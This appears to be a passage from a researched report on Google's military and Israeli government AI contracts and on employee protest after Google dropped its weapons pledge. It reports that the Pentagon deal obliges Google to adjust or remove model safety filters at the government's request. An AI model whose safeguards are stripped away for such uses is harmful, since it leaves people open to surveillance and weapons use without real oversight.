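Google usually answers such reports by saying that Israeli ministries agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Walker gave employees the same assurance in October 2024. The contract documents suggest that this agreement offers little protection. In December 2020, before Google won the tender, a Google lawyer warned executives that the company would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". A 63-page overview on an Israeli government website says that only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply to Nimbus. Israel's Finance Ministry told The Intercept that these terms are confidential. A Google spokesperson would not discuss them, saying only that Google had been clear about the contract and that "nothing has changed".

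Before it signed the contract, Google estimated in an internal report from early 2021 that an Israeli cloud data centre could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027. It also warned that its services could be linked to human rights violations, including in the West Bank, and expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel used them. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired to vet the deal, advised it to withhold AI and machine learning from the Israeli military. Google nevertheless made its full set of cloud AI tools available to state customers, including the Defense Ministry, as The Intercept reported in 2022. When The Intercept published the internal findings in May 2025, Google declined to answer its detailed questions and sent the statement it had used before.

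In October 2025, *+972*, Local Call and *The Guardian* reported on leaked Finance Ministry documents that included a final version of the contract. It reportedly bars Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if Israel breaks their terms or the companies change their policies, and sets financial penalties if they try. Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. If a foreign court orders the companies to hand over Israel's data and forbids them to say so, they must secretly warn Israel by paying it a sum based on the country's dialling code, e.g. 1,000 shekels for the United States. Google said it was "false" to imply that it was involved in anything illegal, and would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted.

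Both sides could be partly right about the rules. Israel did agree to the acceptable use policy, but Google said in a second internal report that any conflict between its terms and the government's requirements would be settled in the government's favour. Google would then be unable to enforce a ban that conflicted with those requirements. Microsoft, which was not part of Nimbus, was able to cut off some services in September 2025 after reporters revealed that the Israeli military had stored Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

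These terms show that Israel was free to use Google's AI to kill or surveil people, and that Google would probably not have known, but they do not show that Israel did so. That lack of proof weakens the campaign's more specific accusations. Google's denial is also weakened, because the company had too little visibility into Israel's use of its services to say much beyond what it intended. In April 2026, EFF acknowledged that conclusive public evidence of misuse had not emerged for all the companies, but argued that waiting for it was "willful blindness". It wanted Google to publish an independent human rights assessment of Nimbus, and said Google had repeatedly promised to answer its questions without taking meaningful action.

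### The complaint to the securities regulator

The most specific allegation became public in February 2026, a year after the campaign's statement. In a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the former employee who had called Google's ethics reviews robust alleged that Google had broken its own AI Principles and misled investors. The complaint concerned a request to Google's cloud support, which La Nación's *Medio Oriente* dates to July 2024, when the pledge was still in force. Someone with an Israeli army email address had asked for help with Gemini, which was sometimes failing to identify drones, soldiers and other objects in aerial footage. The person's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company that the complainant described as an army contractor.

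Google's staff made suggestions and ran internal tests, and after several messages the problem reportedly resolved itself. A second Google employee, who according to the complainant worked on the Israeli army's account, was copied on the messages. The Pentagon had wanted Project Maven for the same task, finding objects in aerial footage, so the case resembles the dispute that led to the pledge. The complainant said the footage came from operations in Gaza but gave no specific evidence for this, and the reported documents do not show how anyone used the results.

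Google denied any double standard. A spokesperson said that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, too little for any meaningful use, and that support staff had given standard help-desk information. The spending argument is weak because a small bill does not rule out a trial with serious military uses. Google's separate video analysis service, for example, tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then for 15 cents a minute, so $200 would cover about another 22 hours of footage. Gemini may cost more or less. Google's other point, that it gave ordinary support for a general-purpose product, is stronger, because the pledge's weapons clause never clearly covered such products. Anyone can file a complaint with the SEC, and the agency does not have to investigate it.

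## March 2025 to December 2026: later protests and Google's new military contracts

The pledge played only a small part in No Tech for Apartheid's later campaigning. On 18 March 2025, five weeks after the campaign's statement on the changes, Google announced that it would buy Wiz, an Israeli cloud security company whose founders had served in the military intelligence unit 8200. No Tech for Apartheid's *On Google Cloud’s acquisition of Israeli start-up Wiz* (2025), published the next day, condemns the $33 billion purchase as support for "the Israeli apartheid system". The workers promised to make Google end Nimbus and all its other business with Israel, a broader demand than the one in February. They did not mention the AI Principles, which is unsurprising because the pledge limited what Google would design or deploy, not which companies it could buy.

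On 16 April 2025, the first anniversary of the sit-ins, Emma Jackson argued in *I’ve Worked at Google for Decades. I’m Sickened by What It’s Doing* that Google had abandoned the pledge to win federal contracts under Trump (Jackson, 2025). Jackson had worked at Google for over 20 years and was an organiser with the campaign and the Alphabet Workers Union. Jackson listed three deals that followed "in rapid succession": Wiz, AI for surveillance towers on the Mexican border, and a partnership with the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Jackson called for an "AI arms embargo" but did not explain which products or customers it would cover, or who would impose it. Like the campaign in February, Jackson did not ask Google to restore the pledge.

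That request appears in *Tell Google*, a public letter on the petition website Action Network. The letter is undated and does not name its issuer. It mentions a Google contract announced in April 2025 and says the 2024 sit-ins happened "last year", so it must date from between April and December 2025. It also refers to No Tech for Apartheid in the third person, which suggests that outside supporters wrote it, although the campaign may have helped. The letter asks Google to "re-establish" its AI Principles, evidently meaning the deleted pledge.

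The campaign's largest later effort at Google was a February 2026 petition about the company's dealings with the Department of Homeland Security and two of its agencies, ICE and Customs and Border Protection. More than 1,000 Google workers signed in under a week, according to No Tech for Apartheid's *1000+ Google Workers Demand End To Company’s ICE Contracts* (2026). They wanted executives to acknowledge ICE's raids, answer questions about ICE contracts, protect all workers from the agency and disclose Google's part in immigration enforcement, surveillance and war. Ending the contracts, the demand in the headline, is not one of these four, but elsewhere in the petition the workers called on Google to divest from the partnerships.

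This drew far more support than the campaign's first letter in 2021, which had fewer than 100 signatures from Google at publication. The subject may have attracted signers, since some of their colleagues could themselves face ICE. A demand for protection at work might also be easier to defend under US labour law than a protest against Nimbus. The campaign's release does not mention the lost pledge, but it quotes a worker called Alex, who remembered joining Google just after staff had stopped it from contracting with the US military. Alex overstates the 2018 victory, in which Google gave up one contract but kept the right to take others.

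### Lockheed Martin and the border towers

Google and Lockheed Martin have confirmed their partnership. In March 2025, seven weeks after Google removed the pledge, Google Cloud (2025) announced that the companies intended to integrate Google's generative AI into Lockheed's AI Factory, a system for training and running AI models, for use in national security, aerospace and science. In October, Google Cloud announced a plan to run Gemini on Lockheed's own air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks (*Lockheed Martin and Google Public Sector to Bring Generative AI*, 2025). Lockheed would start with unclassified systems, move on to classified ones, and give staff across the company access.

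The public letter said such work would allow Lockheed to develop "deadlier weapons". That could happen, since Lockheed's engineers design weapons and could use Gemini to help them. But the companies announced a general tool for employees, which probably did not have injury as its "principal purpose" under the 2018 pledge. The timing suggests that removing the pledge opened the way for the deal, but Google could arguably have made the same deal a year earlier, while the pledge was in force.

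Google's border work is a weaker example of what followed the pledge's removal. The Intercept's *Google Is Helping the Trump Administration Deploy AI Along the Mexican Border* (2025) used federal contract documents to show that Google was involved in CBP's plan to upgrade its surveillance towers. According to Latin Times' summary of the findings, the project covers 50 towers in Arizona, built by the Israeli arms company Elbit, and would let CBP detect people and vehicles without a human watching the cameras. IBM and Equitus supply the detection software. Google's cloud is the hub that connects their products, according to Futurism, which also notes that the project began under President Joe Biden. The public letter's description of this as CBP acquiring Google's machine learning was therefore probably wrong, although the system does depend on Google.

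The Intercept (2020) reported that CBP had already accepted a proposal in August 2020 to use Google Cloud for the AI work of its innovation team, which was developing a "virtual" border wall of towers and drones. Thomas Kurian told employees that October that Google was not working on any project connected with immigration enforcement at the southern border, and that CBP had confirmed it was not testing Google's products for that purpose. Whether or not his assurance was accurate in 2020, it was no longer accurate by 2025. But Google started working with the agency while the pledge was in force, so the border contract is stronger evidence of the pledge's weakness than of the effect of deleting it.

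### The Pentagon agreement

On 27 April 2026 Google amended an existing contract with the US Defense Department to let the department use its AI for classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that the amendment included API access, which lets a customer's own software send requests to Google's models. The department may use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Google was already offering Gemini for secret and top-secret work by May 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

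Google and the Pentagon agreed that the AI is not meant for autonomous weapons, including target selection, or for mass surveillance within the United States, and that it "should not be used" for either without appropriate human oversight and control. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. "Should not" expresses an expectation, whereas a binding clause would normally use "must not" or "shall not". IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* therefore overstates the wording when it describes it as a bar on such uses.

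Two other terms weaken it further. Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Nolan that Google must remove any safeguard in the model that prevents something lawful the government wants to do. The main remaining limit on the Pentagon is therefore the law. Legal experts pointed out that US agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance of Americans.

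Even if the clause were binding, it would also be narrower than the 2018 pledge. It does not cover weapons under human control, and it limits only domestic surveillance, while the pledge excluded surveillance that violated international norms anywhere. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon seemed to contain at least some guarantee against mass domestic surveillance, which Google's lacks, but OpenAI has published only part of its contract.

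The agreement bears out the campaign's expectation that Google would seek more military work. It fits less well with the campaign's specific warning in February 2025 about custom military AI, because the Pentagon obtained one of the "base technologies" that had worried the campaign less, with very few restrictions. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that this was itself dangerous, because nobody had trained or evaluated the models specifically for military use. The researcher thought current language models were too slow and too large to run on a drone, and worried more about the precedent for later systems.

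The duty to adjust filters brings the agreement closer to custom work, since Google would be changing its product at a military customer's request. How close depends on what the Pentagon asks for, which is not public. Google has also turned down at least one opportunity to build something much more like a weapon. Bloomberg reported that Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms. Google had carried out an internal ethics review, but it told the government that it was withdrawing because it lacked the resources.

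By June 2026 the campaign's argument had moved beyond the distinction between general-purpose and custom AI. Neocypherpunk Summit's *No Tech for Apartheid* (2026), the description of a talk given in Berlin under the campaign's name, argues that most new military systems depend on constant maintenance by technology companies' staff. On this view, engineers who debug a live system take part in the fighting, whoever the product was first built for. This argument fits the Pentagon agreement better than the February warning does, and it would also apply to the help-desk exchange in the 2026 whistleblower complaint if the Israeli army used the results. However, it would be hard to apply consistently, because a company may fix a fault for all its customers at once.

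Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and plans to continue. It told the BBC, according to EconoTimes, that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable use policies and AI Principles, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. The drone contest suggests that these reviews sometimes affect Google's decisions. But when Google signs a contract that allows use for any lawful purpose, it cannot yet know what those purposes will be, and it gives up the right to veto them later.

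Google can also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted similar terms. Anthropic refused them, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. The risk of similar treatment is a serious commercial reason to sign, but it doesn't explain why Google accepted weaker wording than OpenAI appears to have obtained.

### Staff opposition outside the campaign

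On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. They came from Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions, and included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The signers argued that people who work closely with AI have a responsibility to prevent its most dangerous uses, as SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026) reports. The letter later gathered about 1,000 signatures. No Tech for Apartheid does not appear to have organised the letter. The campaign was also not behind an earlier petition, started by Alex Turner in February, that asked Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to stop such a deal and gathered about 250 signatures.

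A week after the signing, DeepMind staff in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They wanted to end the US and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI. They also wanted Google to restore the pledge, which No Tech for Apartheid had not requested in February 2025. Their other demands included an independent ethics body and a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds. The CWU said that 98% of its members at DeepMind had backed the bid in a vote. Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionize". Both statements can be true because only existing union members voted, as Nolan (2026) explains in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.

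Later that month, a former DeepMind engineer in London brought a legal claim over the end of his job, alleging unfair dismissal, discrimination against his belief that nobody should be complicit in war crimes, and mistreatment as a whistleblower. *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower*, by Foxglove, the legal campaign group supporting him, says he had helped to organise an internal petition, signed by several hundred colleagues, to restore the pledge. He also handed out flyers accusing Google of providing military AI to "forces committing genocide". Foxglove does not connect him with No Tech for Apartheid.

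Google and the engineer disagree about whether it dismissed him. According to *AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal* (Booth, 2026), Google concluded after meetings with him that he had resigned, which he denies. Google DeepMind said that his account "does not accurately reflect the facts", and its position is understood to be that it would not fire anyone for expressing opinions within company policy. Sources also differ on the date of the alleged dismissal, which Foxglove puts in October 2025 and Booth in September. If the tribunal accepts that he was dismissed, his claim about belief may avoid the main difficulty the American workers face, because he would not have to show that the protest was about working conditions.

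Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who worked on AI for electricity grids, chose to leave. She had learned more about Nimbus while on maternity leave, and after returning in August 2025 she asked to discuss it at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She told Breese that links she posted to news articles disappeared from internal channels if they contained the word "genocide", because company policy prohibited "aggressive language". She signed the April letter to Pichai and stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday until she formally resigned on 20 October 2026. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) calls this a "personal sick-out". Nimbus was one of her main reasons, but her protest was not an action by the campaign.

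Liguori spoke publicly despite a lifetime non-disparagement agreement, which forbids former employees to criticise Google. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Her decision to speak may well have contributed to this concession. The reported assurance applied only to Britain, and although it made criticism safer, it did not change any contract.

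Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported in June that a Google director had also resigned over the Pentagon contracts. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who had written in April that he felt "incredibly ashamed", resigned in October and told the BBC that Google's oversight of military AI was not meaningful or sufficient. The BBC found that other staff had left or were preparing to, but gave no total.

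### Why workers have less leverage than in 2018

About 1,000 signatures and several resignations did not stop the Pentagon agreement in 2026, whereas more than 4,000 signatures and some resignations had made Google give up Project Maven in 2018. The smaller number of signatures partly explains the different outcome, but former and current employees also say the company and the industry have changed.

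The job market is worse for technology workers. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, said in the *Fortune* article that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened workers' position, and that companies wanted to move money into AI and hoped it might replace engineers. She added that technology workers had never been well organised because employers had mostly treated them well. She also said that Google had learned from Maven and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The April 2024 dismissals gave the campaign's members another reason for caution.

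The DeepMind researcher in the same article said that Google never clearly told staff it was negotiating the Pentagon deal or had signed it, and that some colleagues did not know the protest letter existed. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many employees would have objected.

In March 2026, *The New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract after the 2018 protests. They worried that it might do so again, especially after several of its researchers backed Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon. Their reluctance may have slowed the negotiations, but it did not prevent the deal.

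Another DeepMind researcher told Nolan that workers' leverage had never been very direct and had always come from making controversial projects too burdensome to continue. The researcher hoped a union could restore some of that leverage by winning staff a say in ethics reviews, deployment decisions, or on the board of Google's parent company. The recognition bid would cover around 1,000 people tied to DeepMind's London office, but not Google Cloud, the division that sells Nimbus.
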